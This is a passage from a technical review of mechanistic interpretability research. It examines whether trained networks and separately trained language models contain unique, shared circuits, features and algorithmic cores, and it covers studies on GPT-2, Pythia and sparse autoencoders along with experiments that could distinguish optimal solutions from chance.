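Machine-learning researchers call this problem underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) called a training recipe underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on test data like the training data but behave differently in use. For example, classifiers of eye photographs that differed only in their random seed scored similarly on the standard test, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera not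 used in the training data.

More recently, researchers have sometimes been able to trace such differences to a mechanism, as Gatmiry and colleagues did for the sorting networks that fail on longer lists. In a 2025 search, Qian and Pehlevan found that a task can allow several solutions even when training reaches the same one from every seed.

Whether solutions are interchangeable is therefore a separate question from how many exist. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) argues that observations under one set of conditions cannot show whether two solutions are interchangeable. Solutions that match under those conditions may be duplicates, which succeed and fail together under all conditions, or different mechanisms that happen to agree there. To tell which, researchers have to test them under conditions the solutions were not selected for. Paclet and Duprat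 expect mechanisms with different structures to behave differently under some conditions, though they describe this as an inference from biology.

Artificial networks do have some alternatives that are exactly equally good. Reordering the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change the network's outputs, weight size or total activity. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number also leaves the outputs unchanged, but it can make the network better or worse on weight size and total activity.

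## Does one trained network contain a single circuit for a task?

Comparing the circuits of two networks only makes sense if each network has a single circuit for the task. But a researcher may be able to find several circuits in one network that all do the same task. The circuits found in two networks could then differ because of the method used to find them, even if both networks had learned the same thing.

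Even a network with three hidden neurons can contain more than one circuit for the same task. Suppose the network computes OR, so it should output 1 unless both inputs, a and b, are 0. Its neurons output a, b and a + b, and the network outputs 1 if their sum is more than 0.5. If we remove the third neuron, the other two still give the right answer for every input. If we remove those two instead, the third is enough. Of the seven ways to keep at least one neuron, five work, including these two, which have no neuron in common.

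The circuit made up of just the third neuron also has more than one interpretation. The neuron outputs 0, 1 or 2, so we can describe it as counting the ones in the input. If we treat 1 and 2 as the same signal, we can equally describe it as an OR gate.

### Listing every candidate

Researchers usually either find a circuit and then interpret it, or propose an algorithm and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues (2025) tried both approaches on networks small enough to search exhaustively. The networks were trained on Boolean functions, which take zeros and ones as input and return a zero or a one.

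Multiple circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without errors, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations as a series of logic gates. Researchers can also start with an algorithm and test whether the network implements it. They replace the activity that supposedly stores an intermediate result with activity from another input, and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Several algorithms passed this test perfectly, and a single algorithm could fit more than one part of the network's activity.

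In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) reported that larger networks had far more valid explanations. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, a follow-up on similar tasks, also found many more equivalent circuits in networks with wider hidden layers. Training methods that encourage sparse weights were only weakly associated with having a unique circuit.

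### Two circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2, a small language model. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, the blocks of ordinary neurons that follow each attention layer. An edge connects two nodes if the earlier one's output is part of the later one's input. The graph has about 32,500 edges, and a circuit is a subset of them.

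Their main task was indirect object identification. After "When Tom and Anna got a ring at the shop, Tom gave it to", the next word should be Anna. A circuit gets the sentence right if it gives Anna a higher probability than Tom, so random guessing would score 50%.

The search keeps the model's weights fixed and trains one number per edge, which determines whether the edge stays. The loss is lower for circuits that answer correctly, contain few edges and, when removed, leave the rest of the model unable to do the task. Removed edges carry zeros, so the circuit must do the task without input from the rest of the model. After finding one circuit, Chen and colleagues repeated the search with an extra penalty on that circuit's edges.

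This produced two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both scored 100%. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the edges that appeared in either. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 edges. On eight other language tasks, pairs of circuits shared between 5% and 11% of their edges, with accuracies above 91%.

These figures depend on the level at which the circuits are compared. The two circuits for indirect objects shared 64% of their nodes, so they mostly connected the same components in different ways. The penalty also accounts for some of the difference, since two circuits found without it shared 18.5% of their edges. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reports that measured overlap changes with the pruning threshold and the level of comparison.

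### Is there a common core?

If all these circuits were variations on one mechanism, they might share a small essential part. Chen and colleagues ran the search 20 times, with and without the overlap penalty, and counted the edges shared by all the circuits found so far.

| Number of circuits | Edges common to all, without penalty | Edges common to all, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 897 | 918 |
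| 2 | 292 | 213 |
| 5 | 64 | 41 |
| 10 | 32 | 25 |
| 16 | 23 | 11 |
| 20 | 20 | 11 |

They conclude that the circuits do not converge on a common core. But 20 random selections of this size would almost never all have an edge in common. With the penalty, the number of edges common to all the circuits stayed at 11 for the last four runs, and those 11 edges alone scored over 90%. The results look more like a small core surrounded by interchangeable edges.

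Requiring an edge to appear in every circuit is also a harsh test. Suppose either of two edges can carry out one step of a mechanism, and each search keeps one of them at random. After 20 searches, each edge will almost certainly have been left out at least once, even though every circuit contains that step.

From the 11 edges, Chen and colleagues extracted a circuit of three, which scored 86.7%. It runs from the input to the first MLP, then to an attention head in a late layer, and then to the output. The full model's other edges can make up for the loss of any one of these three, keeping accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two reduced accuracy to about 31%, even though more than 32,000 other edges remained.

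When Chen and colleagues prohibited all three edges, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. It succeeded when they split the task into sentences where the first name is the answer and sentences where the second name is. But the split makes the task easier, because if the answer is always the first name, a circuit can pick that name without working out who is giving the object. The circuits for the separate sentence types therefore don't show that the full task can be done without the core.

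### Backups and parallel routes

Researchers had already found spare components in language models. As Chen and colleagues recount, Wang, Variengien and colleagues found heads in GPT-2 that copy the right name to the output, and backup heads that do little until the main ones are removed. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation after removing important heads or layers, and called it the hydra effect. Ablating an important component can therefore make it look unnecessary, because another takes over.

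Other pathways work at the same time. Makou and colleagues describe a study of Llama-2 7B, a larger language model, in which several pathways together produced the answer, each using a different part of the text.

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits, unlike backups, are also active during normal operation. But when they removed every edge of the first circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to 46%, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges remained. Either the 96 shared edges are essential to both circuits, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. In both cases, the intact model does not have two separate circuits that can each do the task without the other.

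### Finding a mechanism or building one

A search that can switch thousands of edges on and off might assemble a mechanism that the model does not normally use. The three-edge circuit may be an example. In it, only the attention head's values, which determine what the head passes on, receive any information about the sentence. The head's queries and keys are the same at every position, so it must attend equally to all the words it can see.

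The circuit therefore can't look up the right name, but it could get most answers right by counting how often each name occurs. The giver's name occurs twice and the other name once, so a head that lowers a name's score each time it occurs would favour the other name, which is the right answer. The same head may well work differently in the full model, where it can attend to some words more than others.

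How much the circuits agree also depends on what they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues used a different search method, Edge Pruning, to compare an objective that required only the right answer to the task with one that required the circuit to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word.

| Task | Lowest overlap, right answer only | Lowest overlap, all probabilities |
|---|---|---|
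| Indirect objects | 6.4% | 34.0% |
| Completing descriptions of computer code | 10.9% | 34.4% |

A circuit that only has to rank two names can omit whatever the model uses to rule out other words. Fewer circuits can match all the model's probabilities, so part of the variety comes from using the looser objective. The stricter objective still allows more than one circuit, since the least similar pair for each task shared only about a third of their edges.

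Some of the remaining variation comes from arbitrary details of the search. ACDC, a widely used method, tries removing edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal would change the output too much. When Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which ACDC considered the heads within each layer, the resulting circuits for indirect objects shared just 174 of the 608 edges that appeared in at least one of them.

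### Many small contributions with the same total

Chen and colleagues explain the variety by treating a circuit's output as a sum of contributions from its edges. Suppose six edges add 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 points to the right answer's lead. The pairs 1 and 6, 2 and 5, and 3 and 4 each add 7 points, but no two pairs share an edge.

With more edges, such coincidences become unavoidable. There are roughly 10^1,900 ways to choose 1,000 edges from 32,500. If we record the right answer's lead on each of 1,000 sentences and round each lead to one of ten values, there are only 10^1,000 possible results, so many different circuits must give the same result. If the circuits greatly outnumber the possible results, some of the matching circuits will have few edges in common.

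This argument guarantees that two circuits match each other, but not that either matches the full model. For that, the proof separately assumes that a circuit's scores stay close enough to the full model's that no prediction changes. It also assumes that contributions simply add up, which is most plausible for small changes, but these circuits remove about 97% of the edges.

The formal proof also uses a much coarser graph, with one edge for each head and each MLP, so GPT-2 has only 156 edges. With ten possible values per sentence, 46 sentences already give more possible results than there are circuits of any given size, so the guarantee no longer holds. The theory makes it plausible that circuits are not unique, but it does not show that GPT-2 must have the alternatives the search found.

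### Different edges, same computation

Makou and colleagues argue that circuits can look different but compute the same thing. They studied five Pythia language models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on a copying task. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model has to predict D. They varied how common the words were in the training data and ran ACDC three times per model for each of five conditions, which gave 75 circuits. When they removed an edge, they replaced its activity with activity from a sentence without the repetition, instead of zeros.

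Circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but so did circuits from repeated extractions for words of the same frequency. In the largest model, two circuits shared 38.5% of their edges on average when the words had the same frequency and 36.6% when they didn't. As few as 21% of the edges appeared in all three extractions for a condition. Yet these circuits did equally well on one another's test sentences, to within about 2%.

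Makou and colleagues then tested whether the edges found for only one condition were specialised for it. They started from the edges common to all five conditions and added those unique to one. On average, the added edges helped with the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as with the condition they came from. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough for nearly the full accuracy in all but the smallest model. These edges included most of the heads in a known copying mechanism, in which some heads attend to the previous word and others use this information to find an earlier match and copy what came next.

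Makou and colleagues' tests can detect real differences. The researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to give a memorised answer after another. Ablations confirmed that six of these networks used different components for the two rules, and the tests found different edges and different functions.

They compare edges that appear in only one condition to Gould and Lewontin's spandrels, although these edges are by-products of the extraction method and not of how the model learned.

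The circuits were not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits for rarer words scored 92% on more common words, but circuits for more common words scored only 72% on rarer ones. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the circuits for rarer words having more edges.

Another of their tests gives weaker evidence for a single mechanism. They replaced the model's activity at the last position with activity from a sentence in another condition, and in the four larger models the output switched to that sentence's answer at least 94% of the time. This shows that each of these models stores the answer in the same format across conditions. But if a model has already found the answer by that point, the test can't show whether it found it in the same way.

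These results also don't settle whether the circuits in GPT-2 share a mechanism, because Makou and colleagues didn't search for circuits with as little overlap as possible. But the results show that different edges are not enough to establish that two circuits have different mechanisms.

A model sometimes uses different mechanisms for different examples of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) argues that averaging over all the examples can merge these mechanisms into one circuit, so it groups the examples before extracting circuits. In one case from Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for problems with three operands also handled problems with two, but the circuit for two operands did not handle three.

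### The parts depend on the method too

Heads and MLPs may not be the best parts to divide a model into. Many researchers instead use features found by sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to represent a model's activity at one point in the model as a sum of a few features from a long list. Each feature is a direction in the space of possible activity. But an autoencoder also starts from random weights, so training a new one on the same model can produce a different list of features.

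Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. Two lists of about 32,000 features for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and lists of 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical list appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear interpretations, so a feature that makes sense to a researcher may be absent from the next run. An older type of autoencoder gave more consistent lists.

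Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement with a looser matching rule. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, and the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. But most features appeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction of the model's activity much more than removing four times as many unstable ones.

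The unstable features were not just noise either. Together, they covered nearly the same region of activity space in every run, but each run divided it up differently. In four dimensions, for example, we can use the usual axes or these four directions:

(½, ½, ½, ½), (½, ½, −½, −½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, −½, −½, ½)

Either set can describe every point. But no direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.5 with any direction in the other. Both studies required at least 0.7 for a match, so by this standard the two sets would have no features in common.

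A model's activity may be built from a fixed list of features, with only a few active at a time. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that such a list is unique under certain conditions, including that the features occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Any shorter list that described the activity exactly would need at least twice as many active features for some inputs.

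The theorem suggests that larger autoencoders should keep the features that smaller ones find, though it does not show that real models are built this way. In two models that represent texts as lists of numbers, about 70% of the features in autoencoders of size 4,000 reappeared in all the larger ones, up to size 131,000. However, Paulo and Belrose found that larger autoencoders agree less between random seeds. A stable set of common features could therefore exist alongside many that depend on the seed.

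Reproducible features may not reflect what a model learned in training. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders found plausible features even in transformers with random weights.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the weights instead of the activity. Their method splits each weight matrix into simple pieces, with the aim that as few as possible matter for any one input. Removing the other pieces, fully or partly and in any combination, should not change the output, and the method searches for the combinations that do the most damage. This test is stricter than setting all the other pieces to zero, which should reduce the risk of mistaking an artificial mechanism for the model's own.

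The pieces that Bushnaq and colleagues identified in the attention layers of a language model with 67 million parameters typically spanned several heads. Circuits that select different heads could therefore contain different parts of one mechanism. The researchers consider their pieces good candidates for the model's true mechanisms, but caution that this assumes such mechanisms exist in realistic networks.

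### Would the best network be redundant?

All the circuits in one network come from the same trained weights. Training therefore did not choose one over another, and we can't rank them by the full network's loss or weight size. We can still ask whether a network with several routes to an answer is better than a network with one.

For weight size, this depends on how many weights each route has in series. Suppose a route's strength is the product of its weights, and separate routes share no weights. The table shows the smallest sum of squared weights that gives the same total strength, relative to the sum a single route needs.

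| Weights in series | One route | Two equal routes | Four equal routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.59 |

Redundancy reduces the total squared weight only if a single weight determines each route's strength, as in Schiffman's explanation of why weight decay adds frequencies in modular addition. Routes through a transformer usually pass through several weight matrices, so a preference for small weights would, by itself, tend to favour fewer routes. But real routes also share weights, so an additional route can add less to the total than the table suggests.

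Redundancy is easier to justify if the network has to tolerate damage. Suppose training randomly silences units, which disables each route 10% of the time. A network with one route then fails on 10% of the examples, while a network with two independent routes that are each sufficient fails on 1%. The redundant network could therefore be optimal for the training loss, even though it isn't the smallest network that can do the task.

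But the redundancy could be left over from training a network with more capacity than it needs. Wider Boolean networks contain more equivalent circuits, which fits this explanation. It would also fit an optimal network that uses the extra width for protection, so counting circuits can't distinguish the two explanations.

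## Do separately trained language models share circuits?

Because a single network can contain several circuits for the same task, researchers who compare language models often compare things they can study without searching for circuits, such as neurons, attention patterns or the information held at a layer. *Position* (2026) points out, however, that most circuit studies examine only one model, often at a single point in its training.

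In an early comparison of individual neurons, *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) used 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to compare the neurons' responses across five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Only 1–5% of the neurons were universal, meaning that they consistently responded to the same inputs as a neuron in the other models. These neurons usually had a clear interpretation. For example, some switch off attention heads, and others raise or lower the probability of a particular set of words. A follow-up study of five GPT-2 models, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that over 80% of universal neurons were still universal at later stages of training, and that ablating them significantly increased the loss.

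The other neurons may still perform the same computations in every model. Two networks can spread the same information over different neurons, and comparing neurons one at a time would not reveal this.

### One recipe, many seeds

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides a larger sample, with ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determines the starting weights and how the training documents are packed into batches. Only two of the 50 runs had unusual accuracy for their size, and both had sudden spikes in their loss during training.

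Models with similar scores still gave different answers. On two sets of science questions, agreement between models trained from different seeds ended up about halfway between chance and perfect. For example, two models that would match on 25% of questions by chance would match on about 62%. Around step 1,000, when the models were only beginning to answer better than chance, agreement had been higher, at about 70% of the way from chance to perfect.

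Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found a similar pattern when they compared the next-token probabilities of models trained from five of the seeds. Between steps 16 and 256, the models quickly became more alike because they all learned how common each token is and ignored the context. They then diverged until about step 2,000 as they learned to use context. After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while those of the smallest size ended about as far apart as they had started. For rare tokens, the models ended further apart than they had started. The models' loss fell throughout training.

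Only the true probabilities of the next token minimize the training loss, so models that reached this optimum would make the same predictions. But the models also became more similar when they were all making the same crude predictions, and became less similar while they improved.

Circuits form at more consistent points in training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges and colleagues, 2024) tracked several circuits in Pythia models of different sizes. According to van der Wal and colleagues, attention heads for copying names, continuing repeated sequences and other functions appeared after 2 to 10 billion tokens of training, regardless of model size. The heads performing a function could change later in training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same.

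*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) tested whether attention heads that attend to the previous token form at the same time and in the same position across seeds, using nine seeds at each of four model sizes. In nearly all the models, these heads emerged around training step 1,000. The curves that trace their development had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between sizes. Their positions varied more. In the smallest models, they formed in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

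Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same split for heads that help with ambiguous words. In "marinated lamb", such a head attends from "lamb" to "marinated", which shows that the lamb is food. The head that did this most strongly was in layer 3 in about half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. Ablating such heads in the main 14-million-parameter model made it worse at telling the meanings apart. For the other seeds, they compared only attention patterns and performance, which doesn't establish that the matching heads do the same job. Trott's study of previous-token heads has the same limitation.

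Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained small transformers from up to 50 seeds per architecture. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. In a model with eight layers, the average similarity was close to 1 in the first layer but only about 0.7 in the fifth. Heads in the middle layers were generally the least reproducible, and this instability was greater in deeper models.

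Some of this similarity is built into the architecture. The first token can attend only to itself, for instance, so every head has the same pattern there. This raises similarity most for short prompts, which may be one reason similarity fell as the prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens.

Bali and colleagues also found that the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, was more reproducible than the heads. However, they scored the residual stream with a different measure that ignores rotations of the activity, so its scores aren't directly comparable to those of the heads.

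### Looking for a shared core

Schiffman compares models by what he calls their algorithmic cores, as he did for modular addition. A core is a small set of directions in a layer's activity that a task depends on. To find one, he looks for directions in which the activity varies and to which the output is sensitive.

Suppose a layer has three directions. Activity varies by 10 units along the first, but the output doesn't depend on it. Activity never varies along the second, though the output would change by 10 for each unit if it did. Along the third, activity varies by 2 units and the output changes by 2 for each unit. Multiplying the variation in activity by the output's change per unit gives 0, 0 and 4, so only the third direction belongs to the core. In general, the method applies a singular value decomposition to HJᵀ, where H contains the activity for each input and J contains the derivatives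 of the output with respect to that activity.

As with modular addition, he then checks that the core is sufficient for the task by keeping only the core, and that it is necessary by removing it.

He first tested the method on three small transformers that predict sequences made up of four symbols arranged in a cycle. Each symbol has a 75% chance of repeating and is otherwise followed by the next one in the cycle, so no predictor can be right more than 75% of the time. All three networks reached 74.8% accuracy, although their weights had almost nothing in common.

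Each network's 64-dimensional activity contained a three-dimensional core. Accuracy was 74.8% when only the core was kept and fell to between 24% and 26% when the core was removed. The cores of different networks were nearly perpendicular, with an overlap of about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Two random three-dimensional subspaces would overlap by 3/64, or about 0.05, on average, so the core's position seems to be random.

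The cores nevertheless contained the same information. After the best linear matching, the three pairs of coordinates had correlations of about 0.999, 0.999 and 0.94. Random three-dimensional subspaces of different networks had correlations of 0.89, 0.65 and 0.16, so the first two matches are weak evidence and the third is stronger. Schiffman also selected directions solely for their correlation across networks, and these were neither sufficient nor necessary for the task.

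He then fitted a linear rule that predicts each core's next state from its current one. The rule's eigenvalues, which describe how patterns fade or rotate over time, closely matched those of the symbol sequence. A core that only records the current symbol would also produce this match. Its activity would move between four points as the sequence moves between four symbols, and any four points that don't lie in one plane would give the right eigenvalues. The match therefore shows that the cores track the current symbol, but not that the networks calculate the sequence's dynamics in the same way.

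The shared core is also not the smallest possible. It has three dimensions in the trained networks, but two would be enough if activity (x, y) gave the four symbols the scores x, y, −x and −y. For example, the state (10.5, 9.4) gives the first symbol a probability of 75%, the second 25% and the others almost nothing. Rotating this state by 90, 180 and 270 degrees gives the states for the other three cases. The three-dimensional core is therefore not optimal if the objective is to use few dimensions, but it may be better by another objective, since the two-dimensional solution needs large scores.

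### Singular and plural in six language models

Schiffman next examined subject-verb agreement in six language models: three sizes of GPT-2, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. After "The key to the cabinets", for example, a model should prefer "is" to "are", even though the nearest noun is plural. In every model, a single direction in a late layer was enough to control this choice.

He measured performance as the probability that a model favors plural verbs more after a plural subject than after a singular one, so 0.5 is chance. The intact models scored between 0.81 and 0.93. With only the core direction left, they scored at least 0.92. Removing that direction lowered the score to between 0.10 and 0.24, probably because the models then matched the verb to the nearer noun, which always had the opposite grammatical number from the subject. Reversing the activity along the core direction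 lowered the score to below 0.10.

Reversal also caused agreement errors when the models were writing freely. GPT-2 Medium wrote "all men is created equal", and Llama-3.1 wrote that artificial intelligence "have" made progress. "Has" and "have" were not among the verbs used to find the direction, so the direction seems to represent grammatical number more generally.

When the models were given the same prompts, their positions along their own core directions had correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. Any two models that can distinguish singular from plural would show some correlation. For example, if both place singular subjects at −1 and plural ones at +1, with independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correlation is 0.8. But the correlations stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effects of both nouns' number, so the models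 share more than the nouns' singular and plural labels.

The core directions lie in the last 12% of the models' layers. At that depth, a model must already have the information its output layer needs to choose between singular and plural verbs. The result shows that the models store the answer in a similar form, but it doesn't establish that they identify the subject in the same way.

### Carrying a name through the sentence

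For the task of identifying indirect objects, Schiffman extracted cores at two positions. In the earlier example, which ends with "Tom gave it to", one core was at this second "Tom" and the other at the final "to". The core at the last word could control the answer by itself, but removing only that core often did little damage. Removing both cores brought performance down towards chance, with scores of 0.53 to 0.69 on new sentences, while removing random subspaces of the same size made almost no difference. Together, the two cores had 16 to 143 dimensions, less than 5% of those available in each model.

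He then fitted a linear operator that predicts the second core's activity from the first core's. To test it, he replaced the first core's activity with activity from a sentence in which the names had swapped roles. The operator predicted 61–87% of the resulting change in the second core, although he had fitted it without any such swaps.

The operator also works across model families once linear maps translate one model's cores into another's. An operator from another model predicted 60% of the change on average, but none of it when the maps were shuffled. A model's own operator predicted 77%.

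| Task | Interventions within each model | Comparison between models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting four symbols | Keep or remove the core | Correlated coordinates and matching eigenvalues |
| Singular or plural verb | Keep, remove or reverse one direction | Correlated positions on the same prompts |
| Indirect object | Keep, remove or reverse two cores, or swap the first | One model's operator predicts the effect of a swap in another |

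The last comparison is the strongest, because it predicts the effect of an intervention. But Schiffman didn't install one model's operator in another and check whether the second model still worked. If two models store the same facts about the names at both places, translating the cores at those places would also translate the relation between them. The transfer is therefore evidence that the models share a sequence of intermediate results, but different heads could produce those results. This is compatible with the search that found two circuits in GPT-2 with few edges in common, since different edges could feed the same core.

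### Waves or heuristics in arithmetic

Researchers disagree about how language models do arithmetic, even when they study the same models. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) argue that the models use a collection of heuristics. They found neurons that respond to simple patterns, such as a number in a certain range or a result with a certain remainder, and raise the scores of matching answers. No single neuron solves the problem, but together they usually favour the right answer.

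Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models represent a number as a point on a helix, which combines a straight line with waves that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. They propose that the models add by combining these waves, much as the Clock algorithm does in modular addition. Both studies included GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B and used interventions to test their explanations.

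Suppose a model scores possible answers to 36 + 58 by adding four such waves of equal strength, each peaking at the correct answer, 94. The answer 95 then scores 2.9 points less than 94, mostly because the shortest waves are away from their peaks. The answer 84 scores only 0.19 points less than 94, because only the longest wave differs between them. Such a model should therefore confuse answers ten apart more easily than neighbouring ones.

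The two explanations may describe the same neurons. A ReLU neuron that receives a wave of period 10 and is active only near the wave's peak might respond to numbers ending in 3, 4 or 5. A researcher could describe this neuron as part of a wave or as a heuristic about last digits. The dispute is therefore poor evidence that different models learned different algorithms, since it is partly about how finely to describe a single algorithm, as with the Clock and the Pizza.

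Models may also use different mechanisms for different sums. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compares 32 variants of four tasks, including five variants of arithmetic. Across all the tasks, circuits from one variant were faithful on another in fewer than half of the tests. If researchers test two models on different kinds of sums, they could mistake a difference between the sums for a difference between the models.

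### Do representations converge as models improve?

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh and colleagues (2024) argue more broadly that as models improve, they represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if some learn from text and others from images. They suggest three causes: fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, larger models are more likely to get close to the best solution, and deep networks favour simple solutions. The first two causes connect convergence with good performance, but the third is an implicit bias.

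Their main measure compares which items two models represent as most alike. It is the share of an item's nearest neighbours in one model that are also its nearest neighbours in the other, averaged over all items. Language models that predicted text better also overlapped more with vision models, but the score reached only about 0.16 out of 1. Unrelated models would score about 0.01 with 1,000 items and ten neighbours each, so the overlap was far above chance, though most neighbours still differed.

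Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, object that common similarity measures tend to give higher scores to wider and deeper networks, whatever they represent. When they corrected for this by comparing the scores with those from shuffled data, the apparent convergence in the representations' overall geometry largely disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are near neighbours remained.

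Measures of agreement between predictions can also be misleading. Fehlauer and colleagues consider two models that predict words only from how common they are, one of which favours common words more strongly. Words that are less probable under one model are also less probable under the other, so the correlation is nearly perfect even though the probabilities differ. They therefore compared full probability distributions. Their larger models converged late in training, as the hypothesis would predict, but the largest had only 410 million parameters.

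### Common causes

Models that learn similar circuits have usually also learned from similar text, and most are transformers trained by gradient descent to predict the next token. The seeds in PolyPythias share all of this, so agreement between them can't show whether a solution is good or just happens to be favoured by this setup. Schiffman's six models provide a better test because they differ in size, training data and tokenisation, although all six are transformers trained to predict text.

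*Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) compared how much attention each token in a document receives in 67 models from 38 families, averaged over all heads and later positions and weighted by how much each head writes. A model's ranking of the tokens correlated at 0.87 on average with the other models' consensus for the same document, and at 0.02 with the consensus for a different document.

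Models treat the same tokens as important, but they differ much more in how they divide attention among their heads. Maiorca and colleagues grouped the heads by depth and compared how much attention each group contributes. These attention profiles had a correlation of 0.99 between two halves of the documents for the same model, but only 0.37 between models with different architectures.

To check whether attention itself causes the agreement, the researchers tested Mamba and RWKV-4, two kinds of language model without attention. They measured how strongly small changes to each token would affect the output. These measurements matched the other models' attention rankings about as well as a transformer's did, so a shared attention mechanism can't be the whole explanation.

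Maiorca and colleagues proved that similar predictions are enough to produce this kind of agreement. If two models give nearly the same probabilities for all inputs in a small region, and neither changes too abruptly, they must respond similarly to small changes in the input. Similarly, two smooth curves that stay very close together can't have very different slopes. Among models with the same tokeniser, those with more similar predictions did agree more about which tokens matter. The theorem doesn't require the predictions to be good, so two models that make the same mistakes would also agree.

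Separately trained models might share circuits because they learned from similar text. Trott cites work by Zhang and colleagues that found similar circuit structures in models trained on different languages. This makes it less likely that the circuits depend on particular texts, although different languages pose many of the same problems.

The optimiser also affects how similar separately trained models are. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with Adam and with AdamW, which adds weight decay. In the deeper models, weight decay made heads from different seeds clearly more alike but barely changed prediction error. The AdamW heads might be closer to optimal if the objective includes weight size, but Bali and colleagues didn't test this. They also compared each model only with others trained by the same optimiser, so their results don't show whether Adam and AdamW lead to the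 same heads.

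## Which experiments can tell an optimum from an accident?

Weight decay can make separately trained models more alike, but any bias the models share could do that, whether or not the result is optimal. Experiments give better evidence when competing explanations predict different results.

Experiments can compare three explanations. Training may find the solution that is best by some stated objective. Chance may determine the solution early in the run, regardless of its quality. Or the odds of each solution may depend on how much weight space it occupies, which is known as the volume hypothesis.

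| Experiment | Training finds the optimum | Chance picks the solution | Volume sets the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train many seeds | All runs learn the best solution or one that ties with it | Several solutions, in proportions unrelated to their quality | Each solution is as common as among random weights that fit |
| Measure the gap to the optimum | Shrinks towards zero in every run | Persists and differs between runs | Typical of random weights that fit |
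| Start at a rival solution | The network leaves for the optimum | It stays | It tends to move to larger regions, if the noise is strong enough |
| Change the objective | The circuit moves to the new optimum | A circuit that has already formed stays the same | It changes only if the volumes change |
| Search for rivals at equal loss | All rivals rank lower or tie | Some rank higher | Rivals occupy less weight space |
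| Branch a run | Branches end at the best solution whenever they split | Early branches differ, late ones agree | Even late branches eventually spread out in proportion to volume |

### Counting solutions across seeds

If 100 runs all learn the same solution, there could still be another that none of them produced. If another solution appears in 3% of runs, the chance that it appears in none of 100 independent runs is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 100 runs with the same result show only, at 95% confidence, that any other solution appears in less than about 3% of runs. Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 300 runs.

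Failed runs raise the limit because they leave fewer networks to compare. Gatmiry and colleagues left out networks that never learned to sort, because ablation can't show which algorithm such a network uses. If 20 of 100 runs fail and the other 80 all learn the same algorithm, the limit rises to 3.7%.

Proportions are uncertain too. At equal starting scales, 26 of 100 sorting networks were two-stage, which gives a 99% confidence interval of 16% to 39% by the Wilson method that Gatmiry and colleagues use.

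These limits apply only to the training setup tested. Training the 100 sorting networks only with larger starting weights in the second layer would have produced no single-stage networks, suggesting a rate below 3%. With starting weights of equal scale, the rate is about 74%.

Counting how many training seeds reach each solution can test the volume hypothesis only if we also know how common each solution is among random weights that fit the data.

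### Measuring the distance to the optimum

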